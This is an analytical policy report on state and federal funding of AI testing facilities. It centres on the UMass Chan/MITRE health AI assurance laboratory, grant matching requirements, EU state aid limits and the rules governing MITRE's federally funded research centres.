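Testing seems to have begun around April 2025, about a year after the partners announced the grant and 18 months after the vote. In its issue of 26 January 2026, Worcester Business Journal described the laboratory as established in April and close to completing its first nine months of operation. This points to April 2025, since nine months from April 2024 would have ended a year before the article appeared. UMass Chan's *David McManus and Melissa Fischer Discuss the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2026) repeated the April date in February.

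MassTech and UMass Chan have given no public explanation for the gap, though some of it was unavoidable. They had to sign a grant agreement, and the school needed an agreement with each contributor before it could buy equipment and prepare the space. A funder who wants test results within a year of an award should probably choose a laboratory that is already running.

### What the laboratory has tested

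The laboratory runs each company's AI in a container inside its own systems, often on records from the UMass Memorial Health hospitals in Central Massachusetts. Staff look for errors that could harm patients, and they stress-test the product by running it under extreme hypothetical conditions. They also check whether clinicians understand the product's output, because a doctor who misreads a correct prediction can still harm a patient.

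The best-known test was of the tool for predicting heart complications in pregnant women. David McManus and Adrian Zai, the doctors who lead the laboratory, drew its millions of heart tracings from racially diverse patients. The diversity was important because, as Zai told Worcester Business Journal, a tool can be highly accurate overall and still be unfair.

Suppose a tool is right for 95% of the 9,000 patients in one group and 70% of the 1,000 in another. Overall, it is right for 9,250 of 10,000 patients, or 92.5%. That figure looks good, but the error rate in the smaller group is 30%, six times the rate in the larger one. A laboratory can detect this gap only if it has enough records from the smaller group and knows which patients belong to it.

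The usefulness of the millions of tracings depends on how many came from pregnant women who later had complications. Neither that number nor the result of the test is public. The tracings also came from patients of a single health system, so a good result in Worcester would not guarantee one elsewhere.

Other tests involve volunteers and clinicians, because a database of old records cannot show how people will use the software. The medical school's simulation centre has been testing an app meant to show whether less invasive technology can be used in predictive testing. Staff take volunteers through the app to see how easily they can download, understand and use it. They also watch how clinicians use the information and check whether it is enough to make a decision.

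The centre tests AI only on volunteers, although its director, Melissa Fischer, hopes to involve real patients one day. Volunteers are the safer choice for an unproven product, but someone acting out a consultation has less at stake than a patient waiting for a result, and may well be calmer and more forgiving of a confusing screen.

McManus and Zai first expected to focus on clinical tools, such as those that help with diagnosis or support staff with less training. Within nine months they had widened their aim to include administrative tools, which McManus described as "really not that sexy". McManus's examples of where the work was heading were software that takes notes during appointments, schedules colonoscopies or decides the order in which to send out a fleet of vehicles. McManus did not describe any completed tests of such tools, but thinks health AI may do best to start with less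 risky uses so that people get comfortable with it.

The shift makes commercial sense, but it weakens the case for some of what the laboratory has built. A database of heart tracings doesn't help test a scheduling tool, which requires data on how long patients waited, who missed appointments and whether some groups always waited longest. Administrative tools can also harm patients, for instance if a note-taking program leaves out an allergy. Because hospitals may use these tools at almost every appointment, a small error rate can affect many patients.

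The laboratory has since added a more standardised service for AI used in continuing medical education (CME), the courses that doctors take after they qualify. UMass Chan's *AI-Enabled CME Assessment* describes how the laboratory gives the AI 25 written scenarios from adult primary care and examines the answers for accuracy, dangerous omissions, sound sources, honesty about uncertainty and commercial bias. The laboratory keeps the scenarios secure. The findings apply only to the version tested, since an update can change how a product behaves.

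With only 25 questions, the test can catch a bad product but cannot show that serious errors are rare. A product that gave harmful answers to one question in ten would still have about a 7% chance of giving none across 25 typical questions (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.072). At one in fifty, the chance is about 60%. A skilled reviewer can learn more from each answer than whether it passes or fails, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

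The laboratory also set a rule on independence that the state's programme lacked. It does not accept companies that belong to or work with UMass incubators, including the Massachusetts Medical Device Development Center (M2D2), which supports young medical device firms. According to the UMass Chan criteria, this is to protect the integrity of an independent assessment. Yet the laboratory lists M2D2 among its own main resources, and the original plan was to use M2D2's workspaces for testing. The rule is right for testing, although it excludes some of the local startups that an economic development grant might be expected to help, while companies from anywhere else in the United States can apply.

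### What MITRE contributed

MassTech's committee papers called the project the "UMASS Chan / MITRE Health AI Assurance Lab", but the committee awarded the grant to UMass Chan alone. Fox (2024) reported in *MITRE, UMass launch health AI assurance lab* that the two organisations would run the laboratory together. MITRE had opened its own AI assurance laboratory in Virginia a month before the launch.

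The plan gave MITRE two main jobs. One of its employees, Miles Thompson, would lead the team with McManus and Zai. MITRE would also supply the assessment method, a framework for health AI that covers ethics, technical robustness and safety, transparency, fairness, wider social and environmental effects, and accountability. Subjects as broad as "transparency" still have to be turned into something a tester can measure.

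MITRE's work since then is much harder to trace. UMass Chan's *Our Partners* praises MITRE's expertise without describing its tasks, and MITRE's *UMass Chan Health AI Assurance Lab* is a short notice of the launch. The laboratory's overview still lists MITRE experts among the team, but the newspaper's account of the first nine months named only McManus and Zai as leaders and did not mention MITRE. The article was short, so the omission is weak evidence that MITRE's role shrank. There are no public figures for MITRE's staff hours, or for any money it received from the grant or put into the match.

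The laboratory's leadership may also change. In April 2026 the chair of the University of Massachusetts trustees congratulated McManus on becoming the medical school's next chancellor (University of Massachusetts, 2026). As chancellor, McManus will be an ally of the laboratory but will have little time to run tests.

### What is not public

The laboratory does not appear to have published any test results. Its news page, UMass Chan's *Latest News*, lists only the launch announcement. For the new education service, the assessment report goes to the company that applied. The laboratory has also not made public how many products it has tested, how many did badly or what it charges. UMass Chan's *Application Process* gives companies an email address but no prices.

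The tests may still have done some good. A developer may have fixed a serious fault because of one, and nobody outside would know.

The grant's own paperwork should be more informative. MassTech requires recipients to send quarterly invoices showing their spending and the match received, a report every six months, and an annual report on the project's progress and economic effects. They must also report revenue and new hiring. Neither the laboratory's reports nor its grant agreement seems to be available online.

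In its performance report on MassTech for the 2024 fiscal year, Massachusetts counted more than 1,000 jobs created or retained through six schemes, including this one. It also counted about 630 companies as "engaged, and therefore retained", which assumes that every company MassTech dealt with would otherwise have left the state. The laboratory probably contributed almost nothing to either number, because the fiscal year ended in June 2024, months before testing began.

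Someone who wants to judge this grant can still request the documents. MassTech warned applicants that their submissions could become public under the state's records law, with only narrow exceptions. It must also report to the legislature by 1 October each year on the grants it makes from the fund. A useful request would cover the grant agreement, the final budget, the agreements with the matching contributors, the quarterly invoices and the annual reports. These should show whether the grant was $550,000 or $555,000, who provided the $137,000 and in what form, and perhaps how much of the work MITRE did. They are unlikely to include the test results, since MassTech did not ask for them in its standard reporting requirements.

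## Setting the matching requirement

In Worcester the state required $1 from others for every $4 it gave. Some funders require nothing, and some require as much as they give. The right figure depends on why the funder wants a match, and funders often have several reasons.

The simplest reason to require a match is to save public money. If partners pay a fifth of a $1 million project, the government saves $200,000. A match can also test demand. Officials cannot easily tell whether hospitals or software companies will use a new laboratory, but a company that puts in $50,000 has at least thought about it. Partners who have already paid also have a reason to stay. The US Economic Development Administration (EDA) funds regional technology consortia known as Tech Hubs. In its *FY 2025 Regional Technology and Innovation Hub Program Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2025), EDA prefers that applicants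 seeking money for governance put much of their match toward governance, as a sign that outside funders care whether the hub lasts.

These purposes can conflict. A university that waives its overhead charges saves the government money, but the waiver is not evidence that any company wants its products tested. A $20,000 cash contribution from a company saves the government very little but is much better evidence of demand. A funder who has not decided which purpose matters most will probably accept whatever match is easiest for applicants to find.

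### Match rates and added money

For a public grant G and a match P:

- Match rate = P ÷ G
- Private share of the total = P ÷ (G + P)

The second formula gives the private share only if the whole match is private. If a university or another government supplied part of the match, that part has to be subtracted from the P in the numerator.

Funders' matching percentages can't be compared directly, because some are proportions of the grant and others are proportions of the total. MassTech states its 25% as a proportion of the grant. EDA requires a "match rate" of at least 10%, but means 10% of the total. In EDA's own example, a $50 million programme has $45 million of federal money and $5 million of local match, so the match rate as defined here is 5 ÷ 45, or 11.1%. NIST has required partners to provide half of the total for a planned manufacturing institute, which is a match rate of 100%.

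If a partner pays a share s of the total, its match rate is s ÷ (1 − s). The gap between the share and the match rate is small at low rates but grows quickly. A partner who pays 75% of the total, for example, is matching at 300%.

Neither formula shows whether the grant drew in any new money. Let P₀ be what the partners would have spent on the same work without the grant. Then:

- Added private money = P − P₀
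- Added private money per public dollar = (P − P₀) ÷ G

Suppose, hypothetically, that companies had already planned to spend $100,000 of the Worcester grant's $137,000 match on this work. The grant would then have drawn in only $37,000 of new private money for $555,000 of public money, or 6.7 cents per public dollar, compared with 24.7 cents on the headline figures. The real P₀ is not public and may be zero.

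The result can also be negative. If the companies would have spent $200,000 without the grant but spent only $137,000 with it, public money replaced $63,000 of private money. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, where a grant leads companies to spend more of their own money, is called crowding in.

The grant can still be justified if the figure is low, because the laboratory the state wanted might not exist without the $555,000, even if companies would have spent the matching money anyway. In that case the benefit came from the grant, and officials should not present the match as a second success.

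A funder can't observe P₀ directly, because it describes something that did not happen, but can estimate it. Applicants can supply partners' budgets from before the programme opened, or records of what each partner gave in earlier years. Evidence from rejected applicants is even more useful. If a programme turns down fifty projects and the partners in twenty of them pay anyway, the winners' partners would probably have paid for some of their projects without the grant.

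### The terms of a match

The terms other than the rate largely determine how hard a match is to meet and how much it is worth, although the rate gets most of the attention. The rules for two AI programmes are the clearest recent examples. MassTech's *Notice of Funding Opportunity AI Models Innovation Challenge* (2025) offered up to $1 million each to non-profits and universities that would build AI models for particular industries. NIST's *FY2024 Manufacturing USA Institute* (2024) offered up to $70 million for the manufacturing institute.

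Both programmes accept matching contributions in cash, in kind or in any mix of the two. Cash is worth more to a testing facility because it can pay for anything, including the salaries that capital grants usually exclude. In-kind contributions are easier to get, though, and some, such as a hospital's records or an engineer who knows the product, would be hard for the facility to buy. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum for cash. With a $500,000 grant and a 25% match, for example, a funder could require $50,000 of the $125,000 match in cash and let partners provide the rest in either form.

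**Who may contribute.** MassTech accepts federal money as a match, so a Massachusetts project could meet the whole requirement with a federal grant and no private money. NIST excludes federal money but not state money. EDA describes its match as local, and state and local governments supplied some of the matching funds in an earlier round. These rules make sense for spreading the cost between governments, but a funder that wants to find out whether companies want the facility should count only contributions from companies, preferably several.

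Funders differ on when the matching money must arrive. EDA wants applications to show where the match will come from. MassTech, as in the Worcester programme, pays only after the grantee has received the part of the match due by then. NIST's rule is looser. Partners' money must be spent at roughly the same rate as federal money, and the full match must be in place by the end of the award, although NIST can grant exceptions. If NIST had paid $28 million after two years, it would normally expect partners to have paid about $28 million too. Without a rule of this kind, partners can promise large sums for the final year and then leave before paying.

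Applicants also have to secure pledges before they know what the government will fund. EDA chooses among the separate projects in each hub's plan, and may drop the one that attracted most of the matching money. The hub must then move those pledges to other projects or find new pledges. A company that agreed to fund a testing laboratory may not want to fund a training course.

MassTech forbids counting the same contribution towards two matching requirements. Otherwise a company could give a university one $100,000 machine, and the university could use it to obtain $400,000 from each of two programmes with a 25% requirement. Each programme would report a 25% match, but the real rate across both would be 12.5%. Someone has to check for double counting, which is harder when the two funders keep separate records.

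NIST looks favourably on applicants who offer more than the required match, provided the extra makes the institute more capable. It also warns them not to include contributions that will not realistically help, and can disallow any that don't. The warning is necessary because rewarding a bigger match gives applicants a reason to inflate it. Any match in the approved budget becomes legally binding and open to federal audit, so an applicant who exaggerates may later have to find the money.

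### What real programmes have raised

The table puts several programmes on the same basis. Where a funder announced "more than" a certain match, the percentages are minimums.

| Programme | Public money | Match | Match rate | Match as share of total | Source of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health AI laboratory, Worcester | $555,000 | $137,000 | 24.7% | 19.8% | Private sector |
| Massachusetts AI Models Innovation Challenge | $2,882,219 | Over $950,000 | 33% | 25% | Companies and academic partners, with no breakdown |
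| Massachusetts robotics awards | $6.6 million | Over $1.9 million | 29% | 22% | Companies and academic partners, with no breakdown |
| Northeastern University's AI Jump Start | $2.2 million | $2.0 million | 91% | 48% | Unclear |
| EDA Tech Hubs, 2025 round | About $220 million | At least a ninth of the federal money | 11% | 10% | Local, including companies and state or local government |
| NIST's planned manufacturing institute | Up to $70 million | At least as much | 100% | 50% | Any non-federal source |
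| EU testing facilities | €20–30 million each from the EU | The same again | 100% | 50% | Often national or regional government |

Only the Worcester match is clearly private. When MassTech announced the seven winners of the AI Models Innovation Challenge, it gave one combined figure of $950,000 for industry and academic partners. If universities supplied half of that, which is only a guess, the private match rate would be about 16%. The programme pays people to build AI models, so it is a better guide to matching than to testing.

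The Massachusetts Executive Office of Economic Development's *Healey-Driscoll Administration Awards $6.6 Million to Grow Massachusetts Robotics Industry* (2026) describes four shared facilities. One is a new site at UMass Amherst for testing robots used in farming, health care and infrastructure inspection. Another, at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in partnership with UMass Chan, will let developers test medical robots with clinicians nearby. For these awards too, the state did not separate companies' money from universities'.

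The AI Models winners contributed at least $229,000 more than the minimum, which was about $721,000, or 25% of their grants. Competition is a likely reason. MassTech received 61 applications and had said it would consider the match in light of each team's commitment and financial capacity, so applicants had a reason to offer more. The Worcester laboratory had no rival bid, and its match was almost exactly the minimum. Two cases are weak evidence, and academic partners' contributions may explain the difference, but a funder who wants a larger match could try a competition before raising the rate.

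#### The manufacturing institute

NIST's planned AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute has the most demanding match of the American examples. NIST offered up to $70 million over five years and required at least $70 million from others. The institute would use AI to help manufacturers cope with unexpected events, such as a broken supply chain. It would join Manufacturing USA, a network of public-private institutes where companies and universities develop production methods together and share equipment to test them.

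According to NIST's *AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute Competition FAQ*, neither NIST's funding nor the partners' match could pay for construction, although NIST might allow changes to existing buildings. Massachusetts, by contrast, pays only for capital costs. NIST wanted the partners' contributions to be large enough to "signal strong and committed industry, regional, and local partnerships", but let applicants choose the mix of cash and in-kind contributions.

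The competition has been slow. Full proposals were due in about January 2025, and NIST expected to make the award that April, though it had reserved the right to make none. In December 2025 NIST was still planning to announce the award "in the coming months", and in its review of the year Manufacturing USA described the selection as pending. NIST's page on the institutes it funds still mentioned only one when it was updated in April 2026, and NIST does not appear to have announced a winner or cancelled the competition since.

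Such delays are especially hard on matched programmes. Companies made their January 2025 pledges from budgets that have since expired, and some of the managers who signed the letters will have changed jobs. A funder who requires a large match should decide quickly or let applicants renew their pledges before the award.

The existing institutes are often cited as proof that federal money attracts much more from elsewhere, but the figures cited do not show how much of that money is private. NIST's *2025 Manufacturing USA Annual Report* (2026) reports that the institutes used $160.4 million of basic federal funding to attract over $379 million more in the 2023 financial year, or about $2.36 for every dollar. The National Academies' *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026) repeats these figures in concluding that the institutes are a proven model. The $379 million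 came from state, federal and private sources, so some of it was more federal money, and the private match rate cannot be worked out without a breakdown. The figures also do not show how much the partners would have spent without the institutes.

### European facilities and the limits on state aid

American funders mostly focus on the minimum outside funding they will accept. EU law also limits how much a government may pay, because a generous subsidy to a laboratory in one country could put a laboratory in another out of business.

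The EU's four testing and experimentation facilities for AI cover manufacturing, health care, farming and food, and cities. The European Commission announced a combined investment of about €220 million when it launched them in 2023. Each facility has €40–60 million to spend over five years, or €8–12 million a year. National and regional governments supply much of the half that the EU does not pay. The 100% match rate in the table therefore largely reflects governments sharing the cost, and is not evidence that European companies value testing four times as much as companies in Massachusetts do.

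The rules on state aid apply when a government helps an organisation that sells goods or services. A country normally has to notify the Commission of such aid and wait for approval. The General Block Exemption Regulation lists kinds of aid that can go ahead without this step, and Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1315 added testing and experimentation infrastructure to the list. Governments may pay 25% of the eligible investment costs, with these additions:

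- 10 percentage points if the operator is a medium-sized company, or 20 if it is small
- 10 points if at least two member states fund the facility, or if the EU evaluated and selected it
- 5 points if at least 80% of its yearly capacity goes to small and medium-sized companies

A ceiling on the public share of the cost is also a matching requirement. If the government may pay at most a share *a*, others have to pay the rest, so the match rate must be at least (1 − *a*) ÷ *a*.

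| Operator | Basic ceiling | Implied match rate | Highest ceiling | Implied match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 25% | 300% | 40% | 150% |
| Medium-sized company | 35% | 186% | 50% | 100% |
| Small company | 45% | 122% | 60% | 67% |

If a large company wanted to build a €10 million facility, a single government could give it up to €2.5 million without asking the Commission. Under the Massachusetts rule, which requires a match of 25% of the grant, the state could cover up to €8 million of the same cost. The regulation was due to expire at the end of 2026, so its replacement may set different percentages for facilities planned for 2027.

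The AI facilities can use more public money than these ceilings suggest, for two main reasons. First, money that the EU manages itself does not count as state aid, so only the national part has to fit under the ceiling, though the total must still respect the EU's own funding limits. Second, many of the facilities' partners are universities and research institutes, whose independent research and teaching fall outside state aid rules. A research institute can sell some services and keep this exemption, as long as they remain a minor part of its work. A company that sold tests full-time could not rely on that exception.

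Customers can receive state aid too. If a facility sells a small company a €20,000 test for €8,000, the €12,000 discount may be aid to that company. The general rule for minor aid usually permits up to €300,000 per company from one member state over three years, but someone has to track the total. An American funder has no such obligation, though a record of each customer's discount would help show who benefited from the subsidy.

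Under the European rules, a testing facility that receives this kind of aid must also be open to several users on transparent terms. A company that paid at least 10% of the investment can get preferential access, but only in proportion to its contribution. Massachusetts could adopt this rule at no cost.

### Whether subsidies and matches raise private spending

The strongest studies compare companies that narrowly won a subsidy with companies that narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the subsidy. Most of this research covers companies' own research and development (R&D), and little covers shared facilities.

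Several American states top up the awards that small firms win from the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays for early research. Unlike the Massachusetts requirement, these "state matches" add state money to a federal grant and require no payment from a private partner. *Approximating Exogenous Variation in R&D* (Lanahan and Feldman, 2018) studies the schemes in Kentucky and North Carolina, comparing firms that could get the extra money with similar firms across the state border that could not. It measures their success in winning the larger, second-stage federal award. That is a reasonable measure of a project's progress, but the second award is also public money, so even a large effect would not show that matching draws out private spending.

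Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, provides better evidence on private money. Howell compared small firms that US Department of Energy officials had ranked just above and just below the cut-off for awards from the same federal programme. A first-stage award of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%. Second-stage awards of about $1 million had no comparable effect. Howell attributes the first-stage effect to firms using the money to build a prototype, which investors could then assess.

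This is encouraging for testing facilities, because a good test also gives investors something to judge. It suggests that a small early grant can do more than a large later one. But the firms did not have to find a partner before they got the award, and private money came once they had a result to show. If the same is true of testing, a funder who insists on the match at the start may be asking for it when it is hardest to raise.

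A programme in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna looked more like a matched grant. The region paid up to half the cost of companies' industrial research and up to a quarter of the cost of later development, and the companies paid the rest. Experts scored each project out of 100, and those with at least 75 points received money. *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) compared companies on either side of that threshold and found no significant increase in investment overall. Small companies invested more, by roughly the amount of the subsidy, while larger companies did not.

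In the formulas above, the larger companies' P was close to or below P₀. They met the cost-sharing rule with money they would have spent anyway, and the subsidy replaced some of their own spending. The small companies' extra investment was about as large as the subsidy, so they too added little private money. The region got more research from the small companies, but the cost-sharing rule did not multiply its money in either group.

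Studies of whole industries give more reason for optimism. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used changes in military research budgets, which often have political rather than commercial causes, to estimate the effect of government R&D across rich countries. When government-funded R&D in an industry rose by 10%, private R&D rose by roughly 5%. This is good evidence that public money can crowd in private money on average, but it includes large defence contracts and is weak evidence for the effect of a $500,000 grant to a medical school.

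More spending also does not always produce more work. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that federal research money raised scientists' and engineers' pay, and estimated that the usual studies might overstate the benefits of such policies by 30–50%. The effect could easily be as large in AI testing, where qualified staff are scarce. If a grant and its match raise a facility's budget by 25% but testers' salaries rise by 10%, the facility can employ only about 14% more people.

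The best experiment on match rates comes from charity. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, sent letters to about 50,000 past donors to an American non-profit. Some letters offered to match each gift with money from another donor. The offer raised the money received per letter by 19%, but adding $2 or $3 for each dollar given worked no better than adding $1. In the terms used here, lowering the required match rate from 100% to 33% did not attract more money. Companies, unlike charity donors, have accountants to work out what an offer is worth, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a more generous offer automatically brings in more partners.

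No study appears to have compared similar testing facilities with and without a matching requirement. The most applicable finding from elsewhere is the difference between small and large companies, since a firm short of cash has more reason to change its plans when it receives public money. But large companies are best able to provide a match, so a matching requirement may bring in mostly money that would have been invested anyway.

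### How matches go wrong

The most common fault is relabelled spending. A professor whose salary the university already pays spends a day a week on the project, and the university counts a fifth of the salary as a match. A company does the same with a development team it hired last year. This isn't improper if the rules allow it, and the time may be valuable, but P rises without any change in what people do.

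Federal practice also allows a university to count overhead it doesn't charge as its match. Universities charge grants for overheads such as heating and administration, at a rate agreed with the government. A university that could charge $500,000 but charges only $300,000 may, with the funder's approval, count the other $200,000. The university gives up real income, but the facility does not get another $200,000 to spend, and the match is not evidence that any company is interested in it. NIST would also consider counting the cost of writing applications for other grants, because it wanted the manufacturing institute to find new sources of income.

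A contributor can also recover its matching funds through a contract with the facility. Suppose a software company gives a facility $50,000, and the facility then pays the company $60,000 for software. The facility can report a private contribution, but the company is $10,000 better off before counting its costs. EDA forbids its grantees to pay contractors who also provide matching funds. Every programme should adopt this rule and extend it to contributors' subsidiaries.

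In-kind contributions are also hard to value. Suppose a company lends an engineer for 200 hours and values the time at the $300 an hour it charges customers, for a match of $60,000. If the engineer costs the company $100 an hour in pay and benefits, the contribution is really $20,000. The federal grant rules generally value a lent employee at normal pay plus benefits and some overhead. Software is harder to value because an extra licence costs the seller almost nothing. Ten licences with a list price of $20,000 each look like a $200,000 contribution, but a facility that needs only two would never have bought the other eight.

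A simple way to value a donated item is to ask what the facility would have paid for it otherwise. If the facility would not have bought it, its value should be recorded as zero. Announcements should also give separate figures for company cash, company contributions in kind, university money and other public money. MassTech already requires invoices that record the match, so a breakdown would take little extra work.

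The last fault is that some applicants cannot raise any matching money. If the required match is a fraction r of the grant, an applicant who can raise P can receive a grant of at most P ÷ r. A rural hospital network that can raise $50,000 could get $200,000 at a 25% rate, but only $50,000 at 100%. A university with a dozen corporate sponsors might easily meet either rate. The requirement therefore favours places that already have money, even though a laboratory might add more in a place that has less.

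A matching requirement also favours tests that make companies' products easier to sell, because companies will help pay for them. Companies have much less reason to support tests of whether hospitals' existing software fails for poorer patients, and those patients cannot pay for the tests themselves. The case for public money is strongest for tests that no customer wants to commission, but a funder who applies one match rate to everything will tend to reject those first.

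Funders can relax the matching requirement in several ways. EDA can pay the full cost when a tribal government leads the consortium, and MassTech will consider exceptions. NSF's computing hubs have no required match, though their partners still have to find the machines. A funder could also accept other evidence of demand, such as signed orders for future tests. Ten orders from small hospitals may be better evidence that the laboratory is needed than one large contribution from a company that hopes to have its products tested there.

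## Choosing who runs the facility, and the rules that bind MITRE

The operator of a testing facility chooses the tests, holds the data and hires the staff, and the funder sees little of this once the grant begins. A funder can choose a university, a non-profit technology institute, a government laboratory or a commercial testing firm. Non-profit institutes can seem safer because they have no shareholders. MITRE, a leading non-profit in American AI testing, must also follow federal rules on impartial advice, but those rules cover much less of a state project than a state official might assume.

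### Four kinds of operator

Expertise is the easiest quality to check, since a funder can ask who will do the work and for how many hours. A university with a medical school has clinicians nearby, but its professors also teach and apply for grants, and its students leave. A technology institute has engineers who have tested systems in several fields. When MITRE opened its AI laboratory, Tysons Reporter's *Federal research nonprofit opens lab for evaluating artificial intelligence at Tysons HQ* reported a supporting staff of more than 200. A commercial firm may know one kind of test better than anyone but have little experience outside it.

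Government laboratories can sometimes hire the technical staff they need, despite their reputation for struggling to do so. The United States began setting up contractor-run research centres during the Second World War, when many people believed that federal rules on pay and hiring kept scientists away. Many still believe it, according to Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), a report from Congress's research service. But in 1991 a US Air Force command proposed replacing 500 contractor staff with civil servants, and expected to save $17.9 million a year, or about $36,000 per job. One site advertised 167 jobs in a newspaper and got 3,300 applicants, according to GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), a review by the federal audit office. Officials said the recruits were doing well, but cuts to the federal workforce ended the experiment. AI testers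 are probably scarcer now than those engineers were then, but a funder could advertise a few posts before concluding that the government can't fill them.

The candidates also differ in which sensitive data they can obtain. A university hospital already holds patient records and employs people who understand privacy law. A government laboratory can handle official secrets. Commercial testers have more trouble getting access to developers' secrets, because a company may refuse to show its code to a firm that could become a rival or work for one. The US Defense Department makes this argument for its own non-profit research centres, which in its view have no institutional interest in misusing such information.

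All four are under some pressure. A university wants research partners and may own part of the companies its professors start. An institute wants its next contract, a commercial tester wants repeat business from the developer, and a government laboratory answers to politicians. The funder has to decide which pressure would least damage the tests it wants. For example, a university with a business incubator is a poor choice to test local start-ups unless it excludes its own, as UMass Chan does.

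The Defense Department's inspector general surveyed 229 projects at the department's research centres for a 1994 report and found that the officials who assigned the work generally had not compared the centres' costs with anyone else's. A funder can do better by asking each candidate to price the same job, such as testing one heart-monitoring product on 10,000 patient records, with overheads and clinicians' time included.

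Accountability depends largely on the operator's legal status. Public universities and government laboratories usually have to answer public-records requests. Private institutes and companies are usually exempt, so outsiders see only the documents that the funder holds and has to release.

| | University | Non-profit institute | Government laboratory | Commercial tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Clinicians and researchers with other duties | Engineers with experience in several fields | Strong in measurement, sometimes slow to hire | Deep in the tests it sells |
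| Sensitive data | Patient records, if it has a hospital | Companies may trust it with their secrets | Official secrets | Possible rivals may refuse access |
| Main pressure | Research partners and spin-off companies | The next contract | Politicians | Repeat customers |
| Cost | Low if the staff and buildings already exist | Critics say staff are expensive | Civil service pay, but a long commitment | A clear price per test |
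| Accountability | Public records, if the university is public | Reports to its funders | Public records and legislators | Whatever the contract requires |

The work can be split between operators. In the 1990s the Air Force ranked the work of its systems engineering centres by how easily it could buy the same work competitively. One centre rated laboratory testing the easiest to buy this way, because following an established protocol and reporting the results takes little judgement, and considered the design of whole systems unsuitable for competition. An AI programme could likewise pay an institute to design a test and a cheaper laboratory to run it. The laboratory would have limited work at present, since NIH's pilots found few established protocols to follow, but its share should grow as methods settle.

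A funder that wants a university to run the facility under a lasting relationship could copy the US military's 15 university-affiliated research centres. Each belongs to a university and includes teaching in its mission. The sponsor typically awards each centre more than $6 million a year without competition, and the centres are freer than MITRE's to compete for other work.

### Fraunhofer and LNE

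Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft is a non-profit network of more than 70 applied research institutes. Federal and state governments provide roughly 30% of its research budget as base funding, which is not tied to a particular project. The institutes earn the rest from companies and from public projects they compete for. On these terms, an institute with a €10 million budget would have about €3 million for work no customer has ordered, such as developing a test that companies might dislike, but would still depend on customers and project funders for the other €7 million.

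The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia has paid for AI certification research led by Fraunhofer's institute near Bonn. The institute worked with the federal office for information security and published a catalogue in 2021 for assessing an AI system's fairness, reliability, transparency and security, among other qualities. Other testers can use the catalogue, but they need the laboratory's permission to use the equipment Massachusetts paid for.

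France's national testing laboratory, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), belongs to the state but sells tests and certificates to companies. Since 2021 it has offered a certificate for the processes a company uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. Such a certificate covers many products, but a company can follow a good process and still produce a tool that fails on some patients. A hospital would also want the product itself tested.

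LNE has a public mission because the state owns it, and Fraunhofer has some steady income from base funding. MITRE has neither in the same form. It relies on long-term federal contracts for stability, and the rules in those contracts are the main reason to regard it as independent.

### MITRE's six federal centres

MITRE grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958 to work on an air defence system. It now runs six federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which contractors operate for federal agencies under special rules. MITRE also maintains CVE, the public list of known software flaws, under a federal contract.

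Gallo counts 41 FFRDCs with 12 sponsoring agencies. They carried out more than $31 billion of federally funded research and development in the 2024 financial year. Their share of all such spending rose from 5% in 1953 to 17% in 2024. MITRE's six centres accounted for about $2.4 billion, or nearly 8%, of the FFRDC total.

| MITRE centre | Main sponsor | Type of work | Federally funded research and development, 2024 |
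|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense | Systems engineering | $1,431.7 million |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury, Veterans Affairs and Social Security | Systems engineering | $281.2 million |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security | Systems engineering | $250.3 million |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Department of Health and Human Services | Studies and analysis | $248.8 million |
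| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Department of Transportation | Research laboratory | $163.8 million |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | NIST | Systems engineering | $23.6 million |

The defence centre alone does 60% of this work. At the same rate of spending, the six centres together would use up the Worcester laboratory's $555,000 grant in about two hours. MITRE therefore has little financial reason to please a state or a small health software company, and a state would gain little leverage by threatening to withhold its next payment.

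### The federal bargain

A federal agency gives its FFRDC more access than ordinary contractors get. Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, this includes access to sensitive government data, suppliers' confidential data, and government employees and facilities. In return, the centre must work in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", disclose all its affairs to its sponsor and have no organisational conflicts of interest. Such a conflict exists when an organisation's other work or income could bias its judgement or give it an unfair advantage.

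Suppose a health agency asks its FFRDC to compare two companies' software for detecting fraudulent bills. The centre sees both companies' code and prices. If it could also sell its own product, it would have a reason to rate both companies poorly and would know how to undercut them. The companies would probably stop sharing their code. The limits on competition therefore protect both the companies and the agency's access to information.

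The agency and the centre put the details in a sponsoring agreement, which lasts up to five years and which they can renew after a review. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* (2026) requires the agreement, or the agency's own policies, to cover at least five matters:

- The centre's purpose and mission
- What happens to assets and debts if the relationship ends
- How the centre may use money left over from earlier years
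- A ban on competing with others for federal work
- Whether the centre may work for anyone else, and on what terms

Before it creates a centre, the agency must also establish that existing organisations cannot meet the need as effectively, and that the government has enough expertise to judge the centre's work. Many state funders would find the expertise requirement difficult to meet, because an economic development agency that covers ten sectors is unlikely to employ someone who can tell a good AI test from a poor one.

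MITRE (2025) attributes its trustworthiness to these rules. It says it has no commercial conflicts of interest because FFRDCs cannot by law manufacture products or compete directly with industry. That is broadly true of the FFRDCs, but MITRE is also the company that runs them.

### Where the federal rules stop

The ban on competing applies when an FFRDC responds to a federal agency's request for proposals, so it would not stop even an FFRDC from applying for a state grant. The agency also need not extend the ban to the FFRDC's parent organisation when the parent is doing work outside the FFRDC. The ban covers neither a state grant to MITRE nor MITRE's share of a university's project.

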